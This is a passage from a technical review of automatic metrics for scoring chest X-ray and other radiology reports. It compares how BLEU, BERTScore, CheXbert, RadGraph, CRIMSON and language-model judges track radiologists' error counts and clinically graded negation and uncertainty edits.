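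| Error category | Clinically significant | Clinically insignificant |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Omitted finding | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Wrong location | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Wrong severity | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Comparison not in the reference | 0.30 | -0.03 |
| Omitted comparison | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Agreement was highest, though still modest, for significant false findings and omissions, the categories that would include negation flips. It was poor for insignificant errors, where the highest of the 24 separate values was 0.321 and eight were negative. Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with these counts is not enough to show that a metric is clinically reliable.

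That conclusion seems right, but the low correlations exaggerate the disagreement in two ways. First, errors in a given category are rare. Suppose two radiologists each mark one error of severity in 3 of 50 candidates, with only one candidate in common. Their counts are identical for 46 of the 50, yet the correlation is only 0.29.

The other is that studies compare metrics with the average of six radiologists, which is steadier than any one of them. If two radiologists' counts correlate at *r* and their disagreements are independent, the reliability of the six-radiologist average is

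$$\frac{6r}{1+5r}$$

For significant false findings, an *r* of 0.47 gives the average count a reliability of 0.84, which is good. The average is therefore fairly dependable, even though one radiologist's count is not. For insignificant false findings, an *r* of 0.20 gives a reliability of 0.60.

If two radiologists find the same error but only one considers it significant, their counts differ in both the significant and insignificant columns of the table, even though they agree that the candidate is wrong. The table doesn't show how much of the disagreement is of this kind. Correlating the radiologists' total error counts (significant plus insignificant) would help separate disagreement about severity from disagreement about whether an error exists, and the released file contains the data needed to do this. If agreement on total counts were much higher, the weak point of ReXVal would be the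 severity label, which is the part that matters most for perturbation tests.

This also affects control edits. A tester who wants evidence that an edit is harmless would look for errors that radiologists call insignificant, and the six radiologists agreed least on those errors.

### Report length and comparisons within one study

*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a score computed from the image instead of a reference report, reports a simpler problem with the ReXVal correlations. Over the pooled candidates, the radiologists' error count had a tau of 0.546 with report length, higher than any of the four scores reached in the first analysis. The comparison isn't exact, because Schwartz and colleagues counted only false findings and omissions, but word count alone would have looked about as good as BERTScore.

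The likely reason is that both the scores and the error counts depend on how complicated the case is. The most common impression in the training set is "No acute cardiopulmonary process". When that is the reference, using any of the scores to retrieve a report can find an identical one, so the scores are perfect and the radiologists find no errors. A long impression with five findings has no exact match in the training set, so the scores are lower and there are more findings to get wrong. A score can then correlate well with the error count by separating easy cases from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish a good candidate from a bad one for the same patient.

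A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are two studies with four candidates each. In the easy study, all the candidates score 0.9 and have no errors. In the hard study, they have 3, 4, 5 and 6 errors, and their scores are all below 0.5 but rise with the number of errors. The score ranks all 16 pairs between the studies correctly and all 6 pairs within the hard study incorrectly. The 6 pairs within the easy study are ties and are left out. The score therefore ranks 16 of 22 pairs correctly, or 73%, although it misranks every pair of reports on the same patient that differ in error count.

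ReXVal is open to this problem because most of its comparisons are between candidate reports for different studies. Its 200 candidates form 19,900 pairs, of which only 300 (1.5%) share a reference. Schwartz and colleagues therefore compared only candidates for the same study. BLEU-4 ranked 70.7% of the pooled pairs correctly but only 45.1% of the pairs within a study, slightly worse than guessing. Every score that uses a reference did better on the pooled pairs, by 7.1 to 25.6 percentage points.

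The next table gives the share of pairs within a study that each score ranked correctly, separately for false findings and for omissions. It also gives tau for both kinds of error together. An asterisk marks a share that was not significantly better than chance.

| Score | False findings | Omissions | Tau, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 49.7%* | 0.284 |
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2%* | 63.6% | 0.152 |
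| CheXbert vector similarity | 51.9%* | 62.1% | 0.137 |
| BERTScore | 56.0%* | 55.3%* | 0.134 |
| BLEU-4 | 42.2%* | 49.1%* | -0.093 |

These results are more relevant to perturbation tests than the pooled ones, because a perturbation test also compares candidates for the same reference. The four scores are no longer similar. Of the five scores, only RadGraph F1 ranked false findings better than chance, and only the two CheXbert scores did so for omissions. If the results for negation flips matched those for other errors in their category, RadGraph F1 would be the best choice for a false pneumothorax and a CheXbert score for a falsely denied effusion. That assumption is quite uncertain, because a flip changes one word, while the errors in ReXVal usually come with other differences in wording.

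The comparison within studies also has a weakness, because of how Yu and colleagues chose the four candidates. Each score was used to retrieve one of them, and by construction it rates that report at least as high as the other three. For each score, half of the six comparisons in every study are therefore settled in advance. This holds only approximately for BLEU, because Schwartz and colleagues used BLEU-4 and the retrieval used BLEU-2. BLEU's negative tau is probably due largely to the many false findings in the reports retrieved with it, and RadGraph F1's lead to how few there were in its own. The result is more informative about which errors occur in the reports a score ranks highest in a huge collection than about how far the score would fall after one edit.

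The estimates are also rough because there are so few pairs. The score that Schwartz and colleagues propose had 73.1% agreement (95% confidence interval, 60.9% to 84.4%).

*RaTEScore* raises a related objection to ReXVal, that raw error counts are not normalised for how much a report contains. Dividing the number of errors by the number of findings would reduce the advantage of short reports. But the measure of severity would then be diluted in the same way as the metrics' scores, with a false pneumothorax counting for less in a report with more findings. Comparing candidate reports within one study removes most of the length problem and keeps each error at its full weight.

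### Ratings of machine-written reports

ReXVal's candidate reports were all written by radiologists about other patients. Xu and colleagues extended the method to drafts from three report generators (CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and a model released with the CheXpert Plus collection). Their reference reports come from three collections instead of one and include 148 findings sections as well as 60 impressions. They kept ReXVal's six error categories and added a seventh for inarticulate or ungrammatical text.

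The scores that did well on ReXVal did much worse here. RadGraph F1's tau over the pooled candidates was 0.011, compared with 0.463 in the first analysis of ReXVal, and BERTScore's was also close to zero. Mixing findings sections with impressions may explain part of the fall, because the two differ in length and style, which shifts the scores for reasons unrelated to errors. The quality of the drafts probably explains another part. Yu and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in their first analysis, where BERTScore and CheXbert vector similarity failed to rank all five existing generators above a program that returned a random report.

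The candidates in this dataset come from generators, so none was chosen to do well on a particular score, and comparisons within a study are fairer than in ReXVal. The ranking of the scores also differs. On clinically significant errors, GREEN came first, followed by BERTScore and BLEU, with RadGraph F1 outside the top three. When Schwartz and colleagues compared ReXVal candidates within a study, RadGraph F1 led the four scores by a wide margin.

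The metrics also ranked differently by report section. BERTScore came first on impressions, with a tau of 0.225, but third on findings sections, with 0.132, behind GREEN at 0.196 and BLEU at 0.168. The intervals are wide, from 0.049 to 0.399 for BERTScore on impressions, so the order within each section is uncertain. But since ReXVal contains only impressions, a ranking based on it may not hold for findings sections, where radiologists write many of their denials.

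None of the scores tracked the number of insignificant errors. A good metric should behave this way, but random disagreement among radiologists about which errors are harmless would produce the same result. The poor agreement among radiologists in ReXVal makes that explanation hard to dismiss.

BERTScore had a tau of 0.251 with significant errors in the added category for inarticulate text, higher than its tau in any other category where Xu and colleagues list it. An edit that removes a negation and leaves a broken sentence may therefore lower BERTScore because of the grammar rather than the lost negation.

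Schwartz and colleagues also ran a reader study. Two radiologists examined 100 MIMIC-CXR images, each with the original radiologist's report and a draft generated by MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad. They judged both reports against the image, so mistakes in the original report counted too. The instructions define a false finding as any claim that the image doesn't support, "including calling an abnormal structure normal". A false denial of an effusion could therefore count as a false finding in this study, but it would be an omission in ReXVal. A wrong side or severity counts as an omission in this study but has its own category in ReXVal. Results for "false findings" or "omissions" in one dataset can't be applied to the other without checking these rules.

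The two readers agreed poorly on error counts. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in counts that reflects real differences between reports, was 0.21 for one reader and 0.35 for the average of two. Schwartz and colleagues compared drafts for different images and measured how often each score was better for the draft with fewer errors. Because the readers agreed poorly, how good the scores looked depended on whose counts were used.

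| Score | False findings, reader 1 | False findings, reader 2 | Omissions, reader 1 | Omissions, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 62.7% | 63.4% | 53.5% |
| BERTScore | 59.0% | 67.7% | 56.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXbert F1 | 48.5% | 60.8% | 64.2% | 51.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | 42.9% | 57.7% | 60.3% | 50.4% |

All four scores agreed better with reader 2 on false findings and with reader 1 on omissions. If the study had used only reader 1, BLEU would have looked useless for false findings and useful for omissions. Using only reader 2 would have given the opposite result. Of the four scores, RadGraph F1 agreed least with each reader on false findings, although it did best on false findings in ReXVal. These comparisons are between different images, so report length may also have affected them.

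### Datasets that grade severity

Several other datasets have radiologists' ratings of generated reports, but most keep the yes-or-no label for clinical significance. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* follows the design of ReXVal. Two board-certified radiologists counted the clinically significant and insignificant errors in each report. RadEvalX adds more reports, but it has two raters instead of six, so the average count for each report is less reliable if its raters agree no better than ReXVal's did. At a correlation of 0.47 between raters, the reliability of the average would be 0.64 with two raters and 0.84 with six.

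*ReFiSco* ("Report Fix and Score") comes closer to what a perturbation test needs. It covers human-written reports from MIMIC-CXR and reports from two retrieval-based generators, X-REM and CXR-RePaiR. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* says that radiologists in the X-REM evaluation divided each report into lines and gave each line one of five scores, with higher scores for more severe errors. These line scores are much more specific than an error count for a whole report. If a line contains only one error, its score directly measures that error's severity.

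The radiologists' corrections could also supply naturally occurring negation flips. Where a radiologist fixed a line by inserting or deleting "no", the original and corrected lines would form a pair that already had a severity grade. Such pairs would answer the objection that testers only study errors they thought of themselves. There may not be many, since retrieval-based generators assemble reports from text that radiologists wrote, and a draft can be wrong about a patient in many ways besides a reversed negation.

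Some newer scores use built-in severity grades instead of grades learned from ratings. CRIMSON, which uses a language model to find errors and gives more weight to clinically urgent ones, had the highest tau in the comparison of ReXVal candidates within a study, at 0.480, compared with 0.399 for GREEN. The difference can't be attributed to the severity weights alone, because the two scores differ in other ways and the error counts they are meant to predict aren't graded by severity.

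The largest remaining gap is certainty, which has no category in ReXVal, in the reader study by Schwartz and colleagues, or in the annotations by Xu and colleagues. A metric could therefore ignore every hedge and still correlate about as well with any of these ratings. The edited pairs by Li and colleagues do treat uncertainty as a separate type of error.

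## Results on negation and uncertainty errors that clinicians had graded

Clinicians reviewed each edit in ReEvalMed as significant or insignificant, a distinction the error counts lack. On the negation and uncertainty pairs, BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 all gave significant edits higher average scores than insignificant ones. Part of that reversal comes from differences in how much surrounding text the pairs contain.

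### Seventy reports and 400 graded pairs

Li and colleagues started with 50 randomly chosen MIMIC-CXR reports and 20 ReXVal reports that experienced radiologists had picked as rich in information. They used the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite the reports, changing one of twelve aspects at a time. Location, severity, description and comparison with earlier images each have separate sets for omissions, fabrications and inaccuracies. The other eight aspects, including negation and uncertainty, have one mixed set each. Each of the 20 sets has ten significant and ten insignificant pairs, for a total of 400 pairs.

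Each pair comes with an explanation of its grade. One significant negation error changed "no pneumothoraces" to "right pneumothorax", which in a patient with heart failure could lead to an unnecessary chest tube and delay the right treatment. One significant uncertainty error changed "may represent atelectasis or pneumonia" to "represents atelectasis", so a doctor might withhold antibiotics. Changing "may be" to "appears to be" counted as insignificant because the two phrases leave the doctor equally unsure.

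The negation set contains more than negation flips. One of its harmless examples leaves out a remark about food in the esophagus. Li and colleagues write that sets like this one are an even mix of omissions, fabrications and inaccuracies, but Lu and colleagues, who later used the same pairs, describe them as inaccuracies only. If Li and colleagues are right, perhaps three or four of the ten significant negation pairs are inaccuracies.

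Other sets also contain some changes of status and certainty. For example, an edit that turned "most likely due to low lung volumes and positioning" into "unlikely the cause" is classed as "noise" (language mistakes), although it greatly changes the certainty.

The paper doesn't report how often the clinicians agreed, and agreement matters most for hedges. It grades the change from "No pleural effusion is seen" to "There is no definite pleural effusion" as harmless. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a score that compares reports finding by finding, uses a rule that depends on the clinical question. If a CT scan was done to look for a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries), "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical finding, and any hedge on a critical finding counts as an error. "No definite pulmonary embolism" would be an error on that scan, while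 the same hedge about a condition the scan wasn't done to look for would be at most a minor difference. This rule seems closer to how doctors read reports than giving the phrase the same grade in every report.

Clinical review of severity grades is still worthwhile, because the severity intended for an error inserted by a language model is a poor guide to how radiologists will rate it. Corbière and colleagues used a language model to insert between zero and seven errors into each of 300 CT reports, all meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists read every edited report without knowing what had been inserted. Over the 600 readings they logged 1,582 errors (about 2.6 per reading), mostly false findings and errors of certainty, and rated only 29% of them significant (about 0.8 per reading). Labels based on intended severity would have marked many insignificant errors as significant.

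### Average scores for negation and uncertainty

The table gives the average score for each group of ten pairs, on a scale of 0 to 100. A good metric would give lower scores to the significant errors.

| Score | Negation, significant | Negation, insignificant | Uncertainty, significant | Uncertainty, insignificant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 83.0 | 24.9 | 75.5 | 45.5 |
| BERTScore | 97.7 | 88.9 | 97.7 | 94.2 |
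| CheXbert F1 | 69.2 | 83.8 | 60.3 | 89.7 |
| RadGraph F1 | 89.2 | 39.1 | 86.3 | 83.5 |

Only CheXbert F1 scored harmless changes above serious errors for both negation and uncertainty. The largest reversals were on negation, where BLEU scored serious errors 58 points above harmless changes and RadGraph F1 scored them 50 points above.

Li and colleagues tested five other metrics, and none scored significant errors lower than insignificant ones for both negation and uncertainty. GREEN did so for negation (80.6 for significant errors and 82.5 for insignificant ones) but not for uncertainty (83.8 and 77.5). AlignScore, a general-purpose program that judges whether one text supports another, did so for uncertainty but not for negation. The remaining three did so for neither.

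With ten pairs in each group, small differences mean little. GREEN's two-point lead on negation would disappear if a single harmless pair scored 20 points lower. Erasing CheXbert's lead would take large changes in at least two pairs for negation and at least three for uncertainty.

The published confidence intervals cover only the average over all 20 sets, so they don't show how reliable these differences are. BLEU's interval for significant errors, 74.4 to 82.6, exactly matches the one calculated from the spread of its 20 set averages, and therefore describes how much BLEU varies between kinds of error. The researchers chose not to run significance tests because they were not trying to rank the scores.

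They interpret the two averages separately, treating a low average for significant errors as good discrimination and a high average for insignificant errors as good robustness. By that reading, BLEU has "relatively stronger discriminative ability", since its overall average for significant errors is 78.5, compared with 97.3 for BERTScore. But BLEU gave low scores to many pairs, and its overall average for insignificant errors is only 41.9, lower than its average for significant ones.

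### Why CheXbert F1 did better here

CheXbert F1 gave significant errors its lowest scores in the negation and uncertainty categories, which fits its design because it compares the status of findings. It gave an average of 99.9 to significant errors that misstated a location, which its labels don't record. Over all 20 sets, it averaged 87.7 for significant errors and 90.4 for insignificant ones, so its advantage is largely limited to errors of status and terminology.

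Scores also depend on the version of CheXbert F1. Li and colleagues describe one that requires an exact match across all four classes, so a change from uncertain to present counts as a disagreement. In the running example, Edit A and Edit B would each change one label. If blank labels count as matches, 13 of 14 labels agree and both edits score 0.93. If blanks are left out, two of the three mentioned findings agree and both edits score 0.67.

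The published averages fit the second calculation better. With blanks included, an average of 60.3 would mean that five or six of the 14 labels differed in a typical uncertainty pair, which is a lot for an edit to one aspect. The low average also suggests that the program did not treat uncertain findings as present. If it had, removing a hedge would not have changed the score. This is not certain, because an edit such as "represents atelectasis" also drops the possible pneumonia, which would lower the score whether or not uncertain findings were treated as present.

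### How missing context inflates the reversal

The significant pairs kept much of their surrounding text, while the insignificant pairs often lost it. This difference can matter a lot. In the running example, a tester might score Edit A in the whole 21-word report but score Control C only in its own sentence, "The heart is slightly enlarged", against "The heart is mildly enlarged".

| Score | Edit A, whole report | Control C, whole report | Control C, sentence alone |
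|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore, if the swapped words have a similarity of 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| CheXbert F1 on presence | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RadGraph F1, average of entities and relations | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

When the control is cut to one sentence, the false pneumothorax leads by 0.29 on BLEU-2, although neither edit has changed. Its lead grows from 0.08 to 0.37 on RadGraph F1 and from 0 to 0.03 on BERTScore. CheXbert F1 keeps the right order throughout.

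This is the same pattern as in the negation results, with large reversals for BLEU and RadGraph F1, a small one for BERTScore and none for CheXbert F1. The difference in context could therefore explain much of what ReEvalMed found, even if the scores responded equally to harmful and harmless edits.

BLEU averaged exactly 0.00 over ten pairs with insignificant inaccuracies of severity, so some of these pairs must be very short. In the published example, "Severe cardiomegaly" becomes "Moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly". A two-word reference has no three-word or four-word sequences to match, so the score is zero regardless of meaning.

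The 58-point gap on negation is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much higher BLEU would score a dangerous report than a safer one when both are full reports on the same patient.

This objection doesn't apply to the high scores for serious errors, because they don't depend on the harmless pairs. Reports with significant negation errors averaged 89.2 on RadGraph F1, while the reports generated by the system in *Libra* averaged 32.4 on one version of that score. A score of 89 therefore doesn't show that a report is free of dangerous errors. The BERTScore of 97.7 is less striking, since it would rescale to about 86 with the baseline of about 0.83 from the translation example, but 86 is still high for a report with a serious error.

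The BLEU score of 83.0 also shows that these edits were not all minimal. Changing one word would lower BLEU-2 to 83.0 only in a report of about ten words, and BLEU-4 only in a report of about 17 words. Since the significant pairs kept substantial context, DeepSeek-R1 probably changed several words in many of them. A one-word flip in a full report would usually score above 83.0.

CheXbert's correct ordering also holds. Matching findings in the retained text raise its score, so the extra context should have made significant errors score higher, but they still scored lower.

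Restoring the missing text to the harmless pairs and scoring them again would show how much of the reversal remains. Outsiders could not easily do this in January 2026, when Li and colleagues' project page still listed the dataset as under review for release and the code as forthcoming, with early access on request.

### A test with five levels of severity

Li and colleagues also checked whether scores fall steadily as errors get worse. They took four ReXVal reference reports and produced five versions of each:

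- level 0 has changes of style only;
- level 1 has minor factual errors;
- level 2 has one significant error;
- level 3 has several significant errors, typically three;
- level 4 has a logical contradiction.

All the scores fell from level 0 to level 1 and from level 2 to level 3. They rose from level 1 to level 2, where the edits became smaller, and from level 3 to level 4. The researchers explain the second rise similarly, since a contradiction can be one added sentence, while three errors change text throughout the report. The scores evidently followed the amount of changed text more closely than the intended severity.

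This matters for negation flips because a flip that contradicts another part of the report may change only a word or two and barely lower the score. But the test doesn't isolate negation. The level 3 example replaces a denial of effusion, edema and pneumonia with a consolidation, an effusion and a pneumothorax, so it adds new findings and much new wording to the negation flip.

Hedging is at level 0, among the harmless changes of style. This is reasonable for the example given, which softens "should be repositioned" to "consideration should be given to repositioning", because the second phrase politely makes the same recommendation. As a general rule, though, it conflicts with the main dataset, where ten pairs contain significant errors of uncertainty. If a dangerous hedge were placed at level 0, a score that dropped sharply for it would violate the expected order.

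A contradiction also may not be worse than three consistent errors. A doctor who notices that two sentences conflict can call the radiologist or look at the image, but may have no warning of three false findings that fit together. The test supports the broad point about the amount of changed text, but four reports at each level are too few to establish a scale of severity.

### Choosing a threshold for each score

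Lu and colleagues, a team that includes two of the researchers behind ReEvalMed, turned the same 400 pairs into a classification task. For each score, they set a threshold *θ*. A pair that scores below it counts as containing a significant error, and a pair that scores at or above it counts as harmless. This gives two accuracies:

$$D(\theta) = \text{share of the 200 significant pairs with a score below } \theta$$

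$$R(\theta) = \text{share of the 200 insignificant pairs with a score of at least } \theta$$

*D* stands for discrimination and *R* for robustness. Raising the threshold catches more serious errors but accepts fewer harmless changes. The researchers tried every threshold and kept the one that maximized the lower of the two accuracies, a rule they call "maximin". Classification makes the result less sensitive to a few extreme scores, and it doesn't matter whether a metric's scores bunch near 0 or near 100.

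| Score | Serious errors caught (*D*) | Harmless changes accepted (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| BERTScore | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| BERTScore with a radiology encoder | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| RadGraph F1 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| CheXbert F1 | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |

Random scores would reach about 50% on both. BLEU's 19% is far below that because it tended to score significant pairs higher than insignificant ones. Of the significant pairs, 81% scored at or above the chosen threshold, while 81% of the insignificant pairs scored below it. Reversing the rule, so that a high BLEU indicated a significant error, would classify 81% of each group correctly. The same reversal would give 76% for BERTScore.

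The reversed BLEU rule works because the serious errors in this dataset come with more matching text. That would not be true of reports from a hospital or a generator, so BLEU should not be used this way. The context problem also explains the below-chance results. Measuring accuracy instead of average scores does not remove the problem, because the thresholds apply to the same unbalanced pairs.

The radiology encoder from Xu and colleagues' software package raised BERTScore's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. Better encoding of medical vocabulary evidently did little to offset the difference in context.

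CheXbert F1 had the correct order on negation and uncertainty but was close to chance over all the categories. These results are compatible because negation and uncertainty make up only a tenth of the pairs, and CheXbert's labels miss many of the errors in the rest. Lu and colleagues do not publish threshold results by category for the four main scores, so they give no accuracy for CheXbert F1 on negation alone.

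### CRIMSON and GREEN on the same pairs

GREEN and CRIMSON both use language models to find errors, but GREEN's two accuracies averaged 47.5%, about what guessing would give, while CRIMSON's averaged 77.8%. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than five percentage points either way, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) compared the CRIMSON and GREEN scores with radiologists' counts of significant errors in ReXVal, separately for the four groups of retrieved candidates. Kendall's tau, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON and from 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN. Two scores can thus follow error counts about equally well and still differ greatly in how they separate serious edits from harmless ones. The comparison is not exact, because the ReXVal figures come from a version of CRIMSON that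 runs on GPT-5.2, whereas Lu and colleagues describe a smaller model trained to imitate such judgments.

CRIMSON's formula helps to explain its result. It extracts only abnormal findings and gives each a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change the patient's care without being urgent, 0.25 if it has little effect on care, and 0 if it is expected or benign. If the correct findings outweigh the false ones, and the reference has at least one finding with a weight above zero, the score is

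$$\frac{\text{credit for matched findings} - \text{weight of false findings}}{\text{weight of all findings in the reference}}$$

A matched finding of weight *w* receives its full weight as credit if its details are right. Each significant mistake in a detail, including the stated certainty, adds 0.5 to a penalty *e*, which reduces the credit to *w*²/(*w* + *e*). Mistakes judged negligible do not add to the penalty.

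Suppose the enlarged heart and small effusion in the running example each have a weight of 0.5, and a pneumothorax has a weight of 1. If the language model makes no mistakes, the scores are as follows.

| Change to the reference report | CRIMSON |
|---|---|
| Edit A: "no" becomes "a" | 0 |
| Edit B: "possibly" inserted, judged significant | 0.75 |
| Edit B: "possibly" inserted, judged negligible | 1 |
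| Control C: "mildly" becomes "slightly" | 1 |
| "There is no pneumothorax." deleted | 1 |
| "a small left pleural effusion" becomes "no left pleural effusion" | 0.50 |
| "There is a small left pleural effusion." deleted | 0.50 |

Edit A lowers the score from its maximum to zero, Control C doesn't lower it, and the effect of Edit B depends on a judgment about severity. These results are much closer to what a perturbation test should show than those of the four main scores. However, additional findings in the reference still dilute the effect of an error. If the reference had six findings of weight 0.5 instead of two, Edit A would lower the score only to 0.67.

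The fifth row shows a weakness that Corbière and colleagues point out. CRIMSON doesn't extract normal findings, so it can't penalise a draft that drops an important denial. Baharoon and colleagues left normal findings out because radiologists differ so much in which ones they mention. That is a good reason not to penalise every missing denial, but it means CRIMSON also misses the omission of "no pneumothorax" when the referring doctor asked about a pneumothorax. The last two rows show a related limit, since a false denial is penalised no more than a failure to mention the finding.

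GREEN's error categories follow ReXVal's, which include none for uncertainty. This may be why GREEN got the order wrong on uncertainty but was roughly even on negation. Li and colleagues also found that GREEN often penalised harmless differences.

Baharoon and colleagues also tested the metrics on 30 small ranking tasks, for which three chest radiologists had agreed on the right order. CRIMSON got all 30 right and GREEN got 10. On the three tasks about false findings, BLEU and RadGraph F1 each got one right, and BERTScore and CheXbert got none. The team that designed CRIMSON also designed these tasks, partly to illustrate CRIMSON's principles, so the 75.0% and 80.5% on ReEvalMed are better evidence of its quality. Even those figures may be slightly too high, because the threshold was chosen on the same pairs used to measure accuracy.

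### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge a pair of reports directly. Lu and colleagues gave eight models both reports and asked them to list every error and label it critical, significant or insignificant. A pair counted as seriously wrong if the model listed at least one critical or significant error. In a second setup, the model first listed the differences, then judged the severity of each in a separate step.

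| Model | *D*, one step | *R*, one step | *D*, two steps | *R*, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| LingShu-32B | 99.5% | 64.0% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 100.0% | 23.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |
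| MedGemma-4B | 49.0% | 9.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

Most of the models caught nearly all the serious errors but also classed many harmless changes as serious. When doing the task in one step, Hulu-Med-32B caught every serious error but accepted only 23% of the harmless changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best one-step balance between catching serious errors and accepting harmless changes. Splitting the task helped some models and hurt others, so the results don't justify the extra expense in general. All eight models predate 2026, and newer ones may judge which changes are serious differently.

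A judge with high *D* and low *R* is of limited use in a perturbation test, because it may flag a change from "mildly" to "slightly" as well as the removal of "no".

Another possible cause of some low values of *R* is a gap in the published classification rule. The rule covers outputs with at least one serious error and outputs with only insignificant errors, but not outputs that list no errors, which the instructions allow. A model that treated "may be" and "appears to be" as equivalent and listed no errors would then apparently get no credit for accepting the change. MedGemma-4B's one-step results hint that this happened. If every answer had been either "serious" or "harmless", the model would have labelled 91% of the harmless pairs serious but only 49% of the serious ones. Empty or unusable answers are a more natural explanation for these results.

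Results on a second dataset also suggest that the low robustness depends partly on the pairs tested. Lu and colleagues made 50 new pairs, all reviewed by clinicians, from Open-i, another public collection of chest X-ray reports. MedGemma-4B accepted 92% of the harmless changes and Qwen3-8B accepted 76%, and both caught every serious error. The researchers attribute the better results to Open-i's short, simple reports. With 25 pairs of each kind the estimates are rough, but a rise from under 10% to 76% or more is too large to be due to chance.

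The team also trained the two smallest models on its own 4,000 edited pairs. MedGemma-4B then reached 75.5% for *D* and 80.0% for *R* in one step, almost the same as CRIMSON. These results may overstate how well the training would carry over to other data, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysed the ReEvalMed test pairs in each category before writing the instructions for generating the training pairs. The researchers prohibited it from copying or paraphrasing the test pairs, but the training data still reflects the kinds of error in the test.

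Nobody has published the judges' accuracy on negation or uncertainty separately. Lu and colleagues report only which category the models assigned to each error. The models recognised negation fairly often and uncertainty less often. When they chose the wrong category, they tended to label the error as a problem of description or location. A model can still correctly rate an error as significant after miscategorising it, for example by labelling a false pneumothorax as a "description" error.

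The closest thing to a result on certainty is a comparison between CRIMSON and a two-step version of the trained MedGemma-4B. CRIMSON was better at catching significant errors of uncertainty, though no figure is reported. The trained model was better at accepting harmless contradictions, with 80% compared with CRIMSON's 30%, a difference of five pairs at ten pairs per category. The published example of such a contradiction adds "Minimal pleural effusions may exist" after a denial of larger effusions, so some of what CRIMSON penalised there may have been harmless hedging.

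## Results of larger tests without clinician grading of each edit

ReEvalMed's results for negation and uncertainty come from only ten pairs per group. Several other tests used hundreds or thousands of edited reports, but no clinician graded each edit. The testers instead assumed that each type of edit was either always harmful or always harmless. In these tests, BLEU and BERTScore often fell as much for harmless rewording as for clinical errors. The drops also varied widely in size between studies, largely because the researchers changed different amounts of text and used different scales.

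### Clinical errors against harmless rewording

Palau and colleagues applied several kinds of edit to spine MRI reports. According to the supplement, they edited only the reference reports and scored each edited report against its original, although a caption in the paper names two versions of MedGemma, a report generator, which suggests that they edited machine-written drafts.

| Edit | Change in BERTScore | Change in BLEU |
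|---|---|---|
| Negations reversed | -6.6% | Not reported |
| Spinal level changed | -5.3% | Not reported |
| Disease terms exchanged | -5.5% | Not reported |
| Paraphrase | -6.6% | -14.2% |
| Structural changes | -11.5% | -12.6% |

Palau and colleagues don't name the score behind the first three figures, but their chart of the same edits shows BERTScore. They conclude that standard metrics penalise style changes more than diagnostic errors. For negation, this is true only of the structural changes, since reversed negations and paraphrases lowered BERTScore equally.

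Even the equal drops are hard to interpret, because the edits changed different amounts of text. One report printed in the paper has 35 words, including "noted" twice, and no negation. The paraphrasing rules replace "noted" with "observed", and those two replacements alone would lower BLEU-4 to 0.845, a drop of 15.5%, which is close to the published average. The negation rules only delete or replace existing negation words, so they would leave this report unchanged, with a perfect score.

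Palau and colleagues don't say whether their negation average includes reports that had no negation to reverse. One of their datasets consists of template reports that list only the abnormalities present, so none of those reports would contain a negation. If the average includes unchanged reports, 6.6% understates the drop in the reports that changed.

The paraphrases may not all be harmless either. The main text gives the example of replacing "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion", but a protrusion is a type of disc herniation and a bulge is not, so a metric's score should drop. This substitution may have had little influence on the average, since the supplement's sample of paraphrases doesn't include it and consists mostly of safe pairs such as "largely" and "mostly".

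The structural changes either added stock phrases, such as "This concludes the MRI report", or repeated the whole report. Some of the stock phrases also have clinical content, such as "No additional significant abnormalities are identified", which is a new denial. The published 12.6% drop in BLEU probably leaves out the repeated reports. BLEU counts only one of the two copies as a match, so repeating a 35-word report would lower BLEU-4 to about 0.49. If the two kinds of change were averaged equally, the drop would then be at least 25%.

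Dawidowicz and colleagues controlled edit size better in their 2024 test. None of their edits flips a negation, but many change exactly one word. The next table gives the average scores for all six types of edit in their 979 altered reports. The CheXbert column probably shows vector similarity, because the paper contrasts it with a label-based F1.

| Edit | Reports | BLEU-4 | BERTScore | CheXbert | RadGraph F1 |
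|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler word replaced by a placeholder | 133 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Location word changed | 187 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Severity word changed | 95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Irrelevant sentence removed | 119 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Sentence about a disease removed | 238 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Normal report replaced by a standard normal text | 207 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

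Changing one word in a 50-word report should lower BLEU-1 to 0.98 and BLEU-4 to 0.95, according to the BLEU formula. The measured averages matched these values, both when the edit made a location wrong and when it blanked out a filler word.

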